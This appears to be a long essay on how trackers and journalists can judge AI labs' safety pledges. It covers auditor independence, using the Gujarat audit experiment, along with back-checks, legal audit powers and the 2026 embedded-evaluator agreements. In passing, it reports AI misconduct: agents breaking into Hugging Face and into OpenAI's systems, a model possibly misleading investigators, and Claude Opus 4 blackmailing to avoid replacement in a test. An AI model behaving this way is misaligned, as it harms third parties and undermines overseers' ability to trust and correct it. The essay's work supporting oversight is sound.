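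### Sealing the scoring rules

An evaluator who wants to keep the scoring rules secret but also wants readers to trust them can seal the rules in advance:

1. Write down the items, the weights and what counts as a pass, and add a long string of random characters to the file.
2. Run the file through a standard program that produces a short digital fingerprint, known as a cryptographic hash. In practice, nobody can work out the file from the fingerprint or create a different file that matches it.
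3. Publish the fingerprint before labs submit their evidence.
4. After scoring, publish the file so that anyone can run the same program and confirm that the fingerprint matches.

The random characters stop a lab from guessing likely sets of rules and testing each against the fingerprint. An evaluator who finds this too technical could leave a sealed copy with a lawyer or a university library instead.

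Sealing proves that the evaluator didn't change the rules after seeing the evidence, but the evaluator could still seal ten sets of rules and open only the one that gave the preferred result. To rule this out, the evaluator should say beforehand how many sets there are and open all of them. A staff member could also leak the rules to a lab. The evaluator can prevent this by drawing the items at random after the deadline, for instance using national lottery numbers, so that there is nothing to leak.

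Keeping the whole test secret would also undo the benefit of giving less weight to evidence that labs can manipulate, because labs game less only if they know that they will gain little by it. An evaluator could announce that published documents will make up at most 20% of the score while keeping secret which documents will count.

A sealed rule surprises labs only once. If the evaluator opens it in June and uses nearly the same rule the next year, labs will prepare for it. Evaluators who can't write new items every year would do better to draw items at random from a long public list, which they can reuse.

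### Whether hidden criteria are fair to labs

A lab that fails a hidden test can reasonably complain that nobody told it what to do. This complaint is strong if the evaluator penalises labs for not guessing a new duty, but much weaker if the evaluator checks a promise the lab published. Anthropic can't expect to know which parts of its Responsible Scaling Policy a tracker will examine this year, but it knows what the policy requires. An evaluator who wants labs to do something new can announce it one year and start scoring it the next.

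A random draw can also be unfair, because two equally prepared labs can get different results and the unlucky one may lose customers over it. Giving every lab the same randomly drawn questions helps a little, but those questions may still happen to suit one lab. The evaluator should say how much a score could have changed with a different draw and shouldn't rank labs whose scores are closer than that.

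Secrecy can also hide bias. An evaluator who admires one lab could choose items on which that lab does well, and sealing the rules would not prevent this, because the evaluator may already know each lab's strengths. A random draw from a public list leaves much less room for favouritism. The list could still be slanted, but critics can read it and object before the draw. Neither method removes bias that comes from who pays the evaluator.

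As critics object, labs learn nothing from hidden criteria before scoring. Afterwards, the evaluator can publish the items it used, explain each decision and give labs a chance to correct mistakes. Labs can then prepare for those items, so the evaluator has to keep writing new ones. Index makers already do some of this work when they revise their lists. If they can't do more, they can hide fewer items and accept that a high score will be weaker evidence of sincerity.

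## Obtaining evidence the lab does not control

Evaluators learn little from an unpredictable test if the lab supplies all the answers. A lab that can't guess which safeguard a tracker will ask about can still wait for the question and write a flattering reply. Evaluators therefore need some evidence that is hard for the lab to shape, and they need to know how much the lab shaped the rest.

### Ranking the evidence

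The table starts with the evidence that a lab controls most.

| Evidence | How a lab can stage it | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's own posts | Describe the tests that went well and leave out the rest | What would the lab lose if this were false or incomplete? |
| Survey answers | Answer easy questions fully and hard ones vaguely | Which existing records support the answer? |
| Guided access | Show visitors the best team or a selected set of files | What did the visitors ask for and not get? |
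| Evaluators the lab picks and pays | Hire the most lenient one, or keep awkward questions out of the contract | Who else did the lab approach, and did it keep any report unpublished? |
| Evaluators someone else picks | Prepare for the visit, or hand over a safer version of the model | Could the evaluator choose the version, the samples and the date? |
| Records the law compels | Read the request narrowly, or bury the important page among thousands | Who can check that the records are complete? |

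Labs have even less control over leaked and court-disclosed documents, though whoever releases them may have picked the most damaging pages.

This ranking sorts evidence by how much control the lab has over it, not by how accurate it is. A lab's own statement can be excellent evidence when the lab is admitting something embarrassing, and an outsider with no ties to the lab may be bad at testing models.

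Whenever an outside evaluator is involved, a tracker should ask who chose the evaluator, who pays, what was off limits, and who could edit or block the report. It helps to ask the lab and the evaluator separately and compare their answers.

Letting a lab choose its own auditor can make a pass weaker evidence of good safeguards, even if every auditor is honest. Suppose auditors often disagree about borderline cases, so that a lab with poor safeguards has a 30% chance of satisfying any one of them and a lab with good safeguards has a 90% chance. If someone else assigns the auditor, the good lab is three times as likely to pass as the poor one. But if each lab can privately try three auditors, who judge independently, and publish only the best result, the poor lab passes 66% of the time and the good lab almost always. The good lab is then only about 1.5 times as likely to pass.

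### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when companies stop choosing their auditors comes from factories in India. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, the state where they also ran the experiment on random inspections.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a firm that the plant hired and paid. Auditors needed technical degrees and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (a little under $500) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees. At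 the prices plants paid, many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions in 2009 and 2010. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover real measurements and leave a modest profit.
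3. Engineering colleges that never audited these plants repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew about these *back-checks* but not when they would happen.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

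Near the end, the researchers also ran back-checks at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of those plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found that 59% were above it. The auditors' false readings tended to fall just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
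| Particle readings that auditors put just under the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings that back-checks put in the same range | 19% | 14% |

The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, although auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit. The improvement can't be due to the more honest auditors choosing to join the new system, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants under the new one.

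About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the others. Most of the reduction came from lower water pollution at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. It did so less than 10% of the time for readings below 1.5 times the limit, and plants with so little to fear from an accurate report did not clean up.

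Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300. They could not test the four changes separately. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but they did not randomise its timing. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers. Even with back-checks, a reputation for leniency would bring in customers if auditors were not randomly assigned. An AI audit scheme that copied only one of the changes might therefore not get the same result.

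### How far the result carries over to AI labs

Independent auditors can easily have the same conflict of interest. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* compares proposals for a market of AI auditors to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and a bank that disliked a rating could go to a more compliant agency. The government had certified the agencies, but their penalties came years later and never threatened their survival.

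Random assignment is harder with AI labs because there are so few auditors. The Gujarat experiment drew on 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes labs as relying on a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. If the draw were among three groups, a lab could prepare for all of them, and the one chosen might lack the right expertise. Random assignment would still stop the lab from dismissing an auditor it disliked.

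The small number of labs is a problem too. A Gujarat auditor who offended one plant had hundreds of other possible customers, but an AI evaluator who offends one of five leading labs loses access to a fifth of the field. However, evaluators are also scarce, which could make them bolder, since a lab can't easily replace them and they have valuable reputations to protect. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that concentrated audit markets give auditors better incentives, but add that American experience suggests these incentives are not enough without regulatory oversight.

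A pollution auditor can also learn a plant's layout in a day, while an AI evaluator may need months to understand a lab's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's business. For example, a body independent of the labs could assign each evaluator to a lab for three years, then rotate them.

Back-checks would also be harder to interpret for AI than for pollution. The engineering colleges measured the same pollutants with the same methods as the auditors, so a large gap usually meant that the auditor was wrong. AI evaluation has no comparable standard. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, says it is very hard to make results informative beyond the exact setting of the test. Two competent evaluators could therefore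 disagree about how dangerous a model is. Back-checks would work better on plain facts, such as whether testers had the final version of the model and whether a safeguard was switched on.

Gujarat's regulator could also shut a plant down, and only the plants most at risk of severe penalties clearly reduced their pollution. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, similarly says in Rubio-Licht (2026), *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testers can't change AI companies' behaviour without other tools, including mandatory fixes. If an audit has no consequences, better auditors may tell the public more about a lab without making the lab any safer.

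Payment from a central fund is the easiest part to copy. AVERI, an institute that campaigns for outside audits of AI, was seeking $13 million to cover 14 staff, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. A levy of 0.1% on Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 would have raised about $16 million. Finding someone other than the labs to run the fund is harder.

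Funding from sources other than the lab can also bias evaluators. AVERI's donors include employees of leading labs and a company that insures AI risks, which could gain from wider auditing. Evaluators should disclose such donations just as they would disclose a lab's fee.

### Voluntary audits and legal powers

The White House accord of September 2026 shares much with the old Gujarat system but has less legal force. Its six signatories agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to develop standards. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, so a tracker should ask whether anyone outside the company will see the report. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed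 his ‘super intelligence’ accord* adds that nobody can enforce the accord in court, though its measures could later become law.

A company could satisfy these terms either by hiring a friendly auditor to answer narrow questions or by giving a demanding auditor full access. The accord makes the word "audited" more common in company announcements, so the four questions about choice, pay, scope and publication matter more.

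California has begun to regulate evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law setting standards for organisations that verify AI systems and another creating a registry of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts whether the state should define an adequate audit. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a state legislator behind both laws, pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate, which can create a conflict of interest. Standards and a registry may keep out incompetent evaluators, but the auditors in Gujarat were already certified when they falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

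Illinois SB 315 goes further by requiring independent audits, so a lab can't avoid bad news by skipping the audit. But Gujarat's audits were compulsory too, so anyone relying on an audit under the Illinois bill should find out whether the lab chose the auditor, whether the auditor's next contract depends on the lab, and how much of the report the public can read.

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers over general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many tasks. The Commission can demand documents from the developer. If these are not enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever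 is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could start using these powers in August 2026.

This arrangement removes the lab's choice of evaluator and adds a penalty for staging the evidence. But the Commission has to protect trade secrets, so an outside tracker may learn that the Commission closed an investigation but not what it found. The Commission also has to find experts who don't depend on the labs. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, writes that most researchers able to evaluate the most advanced systems work for the companies building them.

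### The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) discloses the terms in enough detail to answer all four questions.

The investigators worked under an agreement between METR and OpenAI and were not assigned by an outside body. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for its analysis. This is a much weaker inducement than cash, but it caused another problem because the researchers had too much material to read themselves and delegated much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. METR says it could not rule out that the model had misled them.

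OpenAI set the dates under investigation, June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request. The scope excluded earlier incidents in training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, and its plans to fix the problem.

Within those limits, access improved as the work went on. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the researchers back twice, for six days in total. It first gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they described the gaps, OpenAI provided a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. A lab only staging openness would have had little reason to fill those gaps. The researchers also questioned nine OpenAI staff in some depth.

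The investigators could not run the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This is a reasonable precaution with a dangerous model, but it prevented the investigators from reproducing the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation needs every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and the ability to search the training data. The investigators had most of the transcripts and the interviews, but the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope.

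OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of its scope and terms. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. But METR states at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions. An evaluator who has to accept a lab's right to redact should insist on being free to make or withhold such a statement.

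METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with companies and knew a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It says this affected its judgement in drafting and redacting the report, though it stands by its conclusions. In Gujarat, paying auditors from a central fund and assigning them at random reduced this kind of dependence.

One commenter on the LessWrong posting of the report criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation conducted under very restrictive terms. The commenter wanted access and editorial independence like those of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. That is a fair standard for the law to require, but three researchers who were invited in within weeks learned far more than outsiders could have from OpenAI's posts.

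OpenAI published its own report the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR had not seen it beforehand and did not check its claims. A journalist can therefore cite METR on what the agents did during the attack, but not to confirm OpenAI's account of its safeguards or repairs.

Later agreements put some limits on redaction. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined.

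Employees also have to feel free to talk. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them said publicly that they believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, CNBC reports. One, Mikita Balesni, said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his characterisation and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors. Outsiders can't resolve the dispute without knowing what the employees shared, but they can ask whether future evaluators may interview staff without a manager present and whether the lab has promised not to punish honest answers.

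### Who writes the criteria and picks the auditor

Critics suspect that the labs support outside audits because they expect to control them. The Vietnamese newspaper Báo Quảng Ninh attributes this criticism to Conrad Stosz, a former leader of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He says AI companies want to develop the audit criteria and choose the evaluators themselves, and are not calling for stronger oversight by government agencies.

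The White House accord fits his description, but OpenAI's support for the FRONTIER Act fits it less well. Rubio-Licht describes the act as a bipartisan House proposal that would require leading labs to embed outside evaluators. A company that wanted only voluntary audits would have little reason to back it. The criticism would still apply if the final law let each lab choose its evaluators, so the amendments OpenAI requests will be more informative than its endorsement.

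Who sets the audit criteria can matter as much as who controls the auditor. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) cites a paper Bogen co-wrote, which warns that the industry could capture the audit system and use it to keep out competitors. The paper also notes that industry proposals mostly cover catastrophic risks and may miss harms to civil rights. Even an honest auditor who used criteria from those proposals would not look for the harms they leave out.

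The labs have good reasons to want some control. Anyone with access to an unreleased model or its source code could leak it, even by accident, and a report that explains exactly how an attack worked could help someone repeat it. The labs also employ most of the people who understand these systems, so criteria written without their help could test the wrong things.

Security and expertise justify less control than labs have now. Security can justify background checks, work on the lab's premises and the removal of dangerous details, but not letting the lab choose the friendliest of several evaluators who have all passed the checks. Expertise is a reason for lab staff to help design tests, but someone else can decide what counts as a pass. A lab worried only about security and competence should accept a system in which an outside body approves a list of evaluators, the lab can object to one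 of them for a stated reason, and the body draws from the rest. If the lab refuses, it should explain what risk remains under that system.

### Back-checks without legal powers

Trackers and journalists can't force a lab to open its files, but they can copy the easiest part of the Gujarat reform by checking a random sample of the lab's factual claims with people outside the lab. If a lab says outside testers had the final model for six weeks, the tracker can ask the testers. Customers can confirm whether a safeguard was active, and former employees may know whether a promised team existed.

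Suppose a lab makes 40 claims that outsiders could check, and a tracker checks eight at random, the same 20% as in Gujarat. If ten of the 40 are false, the tracker has a 92% chance of finding at least one. If only two are false, the chance is 36%. A small sample can therefore expose widespread false reporting but will often miss one or two false claims. The tracker should choose the sample after the lab has published its claims, and should tell labs in advance that checks will happen, as in Gujarat, where auditors knew that someone might repeat their measurements.

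It also matters who confirms a claim, because testers may have signed agreements that let the lab approve what they say, and former employees may hold a grudge or still own shares. If two people independent of each other and the lab give the same date, the tracker can rely on that date much more than on a second statement from the lab. If nobody outside the lab can confirm a claim, the tracker should attribute it to the lab and not record it as a fact.

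## Reaching and publishing a verdict

After checking a lab's sacrifices, statements, conditions and records, a tracker has to combine the results into one judgement. Counting passes will mislead if the lab used the same skill to earn several of them.

### Combining tests that depend on the same skill

Suppose a tracker thinks a lab is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. The lab then passes three tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, meaning that sincere labs pass it twice as often as insincere ones. If the tests are independent, each pass doubles the odds that the lab is sincere, so three passes raise them from even to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%.

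But suppose the tests are for a clear safety framework, consistent public statements and a well-worded pause condition, and one communications team produced all three. If every lab with a good communications team passes all three tests and every other lab fails all three, the second and third passes add no information. The odds that the lab is sincere are then only 2 to 1, a probability of 67%.

Most real cases lie in between. Suppose sincere labs pass each test 80% of the time, independently. Half of the insincere labs have skilled teams and pass each test 70% of the time, while the other half pass 10% of the time, for an average of 40%. The first pass doubles the odds that a lab is sincere. But 62.5% of the insincere labs that passed the first test will also pass the second, because most of them have skilled teams. A second pass therefore multiplies the odds by only 1.28, and a third by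 1.16.

| What explains the insincere labs' passes | Odds after three passes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Separate luck on each test | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| Half of the labs have a skilled team | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| One team decides all three results | 2 to 1 | 67% |

Nobody knows these pass rates for real labs, but a tracker can group the tests by what an insincere lab would need to pass them. Frameworks, speeches and announced conditions all require good writing, so together they should count for little more than one test. A sacrifice with a net cost requires money, and a date that former testers confirm requires the cooperation of people the lab doesn't control. For each new test, the tracker should ask how many of the insincere labs that passed the earlier tests would also pass this one.

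Failures can also share a cause. If a lab misses three reporting deadlines because the one person who wrote the reports left, the tracker should count them as one problem.

### The costs of credulity and of blanket suspicion

An evaluator can be wrong by believing an insincere lab or by disbelieving a sincere one. Both mistakes change what labs do next.

Suppose public credit for a sacrifice is worth $40m to any lab. A real sacrifice costs $50m and a staged one $5m. A sincere lab also values the extra safety from a real sacrifice at $30m. The table shows each lab's expected net gain, given the chance of getting credit.

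| The evaluator credits | Sincere lab, real sacrifice | Sincere lab, staged | Insincere lab, real sacrifice | Insincere lab, staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every sacrifice | $20m | $35m | −$10m | $35m |
| No sacrifice | −$20m | −$5m | −$50m | −$5m |
| 80% of real ones, 10% of staged ones | $12m | −$1m | −$18m | −$1m |

If the evaluator believes everyone, both labs do best by staging a sacrifice. If the evaluator believes nobody, both do best by doing nothing, and the sincere lab cannot show that it is different. Only the third evaluator, who makes some mistakes but usually tells the two apart, gives the sincere lab a reason to make a real sacrifice and the insincere lab a reason to do nothing. A lab that valued the safety at more than $50m would make the sacrifice even without credit, so believing nobody mainly discourages labs that sincerely value the safety, but at less than that.

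In 2026, a common form of blanket suspicion was that labs warn about AI only to promote their products or get smaller rivals banned. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that experts outside the companies are just as worried, and that the labs' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. This is good evidence that the leaders did not invent the danger to sell shares, but an evaluator could accept all of it and still find that a lab's promises do not reliably predict its conduct.

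Suspicious evaluators can also end up punishing labs for candour. In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Opus 4 had often resorted to blackmail in a fictional test where it faced replacement, and many people on social media attacked the company over the result. Today Headline's *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, a reposted Fortune newsletter, suggests that such reactions could make other companies less open. It notes that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a safety report and that Google had published one weeks late. The backlash didn't cause either of these, since both happened before it, but it does give labs a reason to disclose less. An evaluator who marks a lab down for publishing a bad test result should mark it down further for publishing nothing.

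The two errors also harm some readers more than others. A researcher who joins a lab because of its promises may lose years if they prove empty, while one who wrongly stays away might only have to take a slightly worse job. If trusting wrongly is three times as bad as distrusting wrongly, a person should trust the lab only when the chance that it is sincere is above 75%. For someone who would be hurt equally by either error, the chance only has to be above 50%. An evaluator who publishes a probability instead of just "sincere" or "insincere" lets both people decide for themselves.

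### Saying in advance what would change the estimate

Evaluators who ask labs to announce conditions in advance should also set their own. Before they see the evidence, they should write down what would raise their estimate of a lab's sincerity, what would lower it, and roughly by how much. Otherwise a critic can treat the lab's disclosure as marketing and its silence as concealment, while an admirer can interpret both favorably.

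An evaluator's planned updates also have to be consistent with the current estimate. Suppose an evaluator is 60% confident that a lab is sincere and thinks it 75% likely that the lab will let an outside report appear by June. If the report would raise the estimate to 70%, its absence has to lower the estimate to 30%, because 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%. So an evaluator who would barely lower the estimate if no report appeared should not plan to raise it much if one did.

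A lab can read these conditions and prepare for them, so evaluators should choose events that are hard to stage, such as an outside evaluator publishing something that embarrasses the lab. They can seal the details if publishing them would reveal too much.

### Reporting a promise

Journalists usually have to write about a promise on the day a lab makes it, before anyone can know whether the lab will keep it. The headline "Lab opens its doors to inspectors" reports an intention as a fact. The longer headline "Lab says it will admit inspectors but gives no start date" remains accurate even if the inspectors never arrive.

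Readers can also see from the second headline what is missing. A reporter can ask the lab about each part of the condition it left out, such as the deadline or who judges compliance. If the lab doesn't answer, the reporter can list the missing terms in the story. The reporter should then schedule a follow-up, perhaps for three months later, and tell readers when it will appear.

Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, from May 2025, shows how a follow-up can work. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it reached the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level, Obsolete compared that promise with the current policy and asked the company about the difference. Anthropic called the 2023 text outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024.

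After publication, Obsolete added that the current policy did set capability thresholds for the fourth level, though not the detailed warning signs Anthropic had originally promised. It also noted that Anthropic discussed the change in a PDF linked from its version history. These additions weaken the charge that the company acted "quietly", which is useful for readers to know.

Readers also need to know how a reporter got the story. If a lab offered an exclusive interview, an early look at a model or a guided visit, the article should say so near the top, along with any conditions the lab set. It should also disclose interests that could bias the story against the lab. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) disclosed that the magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI. Axios, covering the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, noted that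 the institute has long advocated aggressive action on AI risk. It also printed an objection from the French lab Mistral, which said that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download and adapt.

Finally, the outcome of a promise deserves as much prominence as its announcement. If the promise led the technology page, the report on whether the lab kept it belongs there too. A lab that expects wide coverage of its promise but little of the result has little reason to worry about the result. Covering only broken promises is also a mistake, because readers will come to think that labs never keep any.

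### The pledges to admit embedded evaluators

On the same day in September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made nearly the same promise to admit *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a lab with continuing access to its systems. The labs then did different things, which makes their pledges a good case for using these methods together.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic made his pledge on September 12. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI was advancing too fast for safety work to keep up, partly because AI now helps build its successors. He also pointed to the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face that summer, and feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed that labs first admit embedded evaluators, that labs in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and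 that governments then seek an agreement that included authoritarian countries.

Only the first step was a promise about what Anthropic would do. Amodei wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing to this step now", so the pledge did not depend on what competitors did. Evaluators would get "ongoing, employee-like access". They would verify that the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. The commitment did not specify how many evaluators there would be or what they could publish.

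Sam Altman replied on X that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would also adopt employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. His promise was even shorter than Amodei's, so "employee-like" is the main standard for judging what OpenAI did next.

Neither pledge obliges a lab to slow down, so evaluators could confirm that a lab was racing ahead exactly as it said it would. Anyone tracking the essay should therefore record the promise about evaluators separately from the call to slow down.

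### What the pledges cost the labs

Admitting a few evaluators costs a lab little money. Even if each of the six people Anthropic eventually admitted cost it $1m a year in equipment and staff time, the total would be less than 0.04% of its revenue for the first half of 2026. The larger risks are that secrets leak and that evaluators publish something damaging just before a product launch or a share offering. Those risks depend almost entirely on the terms of access, and a lab accepts little risk unless it gives up the power to block a report.

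The labs also had a lot to gain. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and both companies were under pressure over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. Responsible practices help with hiring too. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei as saying that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for some such practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then become more interested in copying it. This could be an excellent way to spread good practices, but it also means that the hiring benefit offsets part of what a lab gives up by making a pledge like this one.

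Outside pressure increased on September 29, when both companies signed the White House accord. The accord cannot explain the pledges they had made 17 days earlier, but it made some kind of outside assessment hard to avoid. Later steps are therefore informative mainly where they go beyond the accord.

### Early reactions

In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, Legum (2026) called Amodei's solutions "relatively toothless". He saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was holding back its own models, and found it unclear what employee-like access would look like in practice. Both points were fair when he wrote on September 18. Anthropic could answer the second by publishing the missing terms of access, but admitting evaluators does not address the first, which was about slowing down.

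In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected even assuming that Amodei's concern was genuine. He thinks the industry should not be allowed to police itself, and he noted that Amodei was calling for restraint while running the company that was winning the race. His objection is about who should hold power over AI. If he is right, the arrangement would be inadequate even if Anthropic kept its promise perfectly, so a verdict on sincerity should not count his objection against the company.

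Supporters argued that evaluators needed this access to do their work properly. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders used to test mostly the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo stood to benefit from the idea because it was trying to become an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing is sound.

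A second Outlook India article, *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, was careful to note that neither Altman's reply nor Elon Musk's fully endorsed Amodei's plan. But it also described the Hugging Face attack as having happened in a joint project between the two companies, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* called it an experiment. Readers who did not know that Hugging Face was the victim would have had trouble seeing why outsiders wanted to inspect OpenAI.

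### What the labs had done by December 2026

Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV, reports that six METR staff received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

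METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic worries that details of the design could leak through evaluators who also work for other companies, though it will generally try to share those details when the stakes justify it. The METR team works under binding agreements, and METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. Anthropic's other evaluators have much less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish.

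The publication terms were probably harder for Anthropic to accept than the desks and laptops. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and a source said that Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks. Giving up a veto it had reason to want is better evidence of sincerity than the original pledge. Press attention may have pushed Anthropic to concede, but OpenAI faced it too.

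OpenAI took longer. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that on September 22 it published principles for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before publication. A delay for repairs is reasonable if a report describes a weakness that attackers could use, as long as the delay has a limit. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

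Apollo will send six people for four months to study whether models work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers, so Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work.

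The table compares Anthropic's agreement with METR and OpenAI's with Apollo. The details of Apollo's access come mainly from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six |
| Duration | "Ongoing", in the words of the pledge | Four months |
| Information | Roughly what internal risk assessors see, with listed exceptions | What is needed for agreed claims, models and periods |
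| Staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | OpenAI selects the staff, though Apollo can suggest people |
| Publication | No veto; METR can dispute redactions publicly | Independent conclusions, but OpenAI can restrict the supporting evidence |

Apollo's terms are hard to describe as employee-like. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. After the dismissals in October, this rule could easily discourage employees from coming forward.

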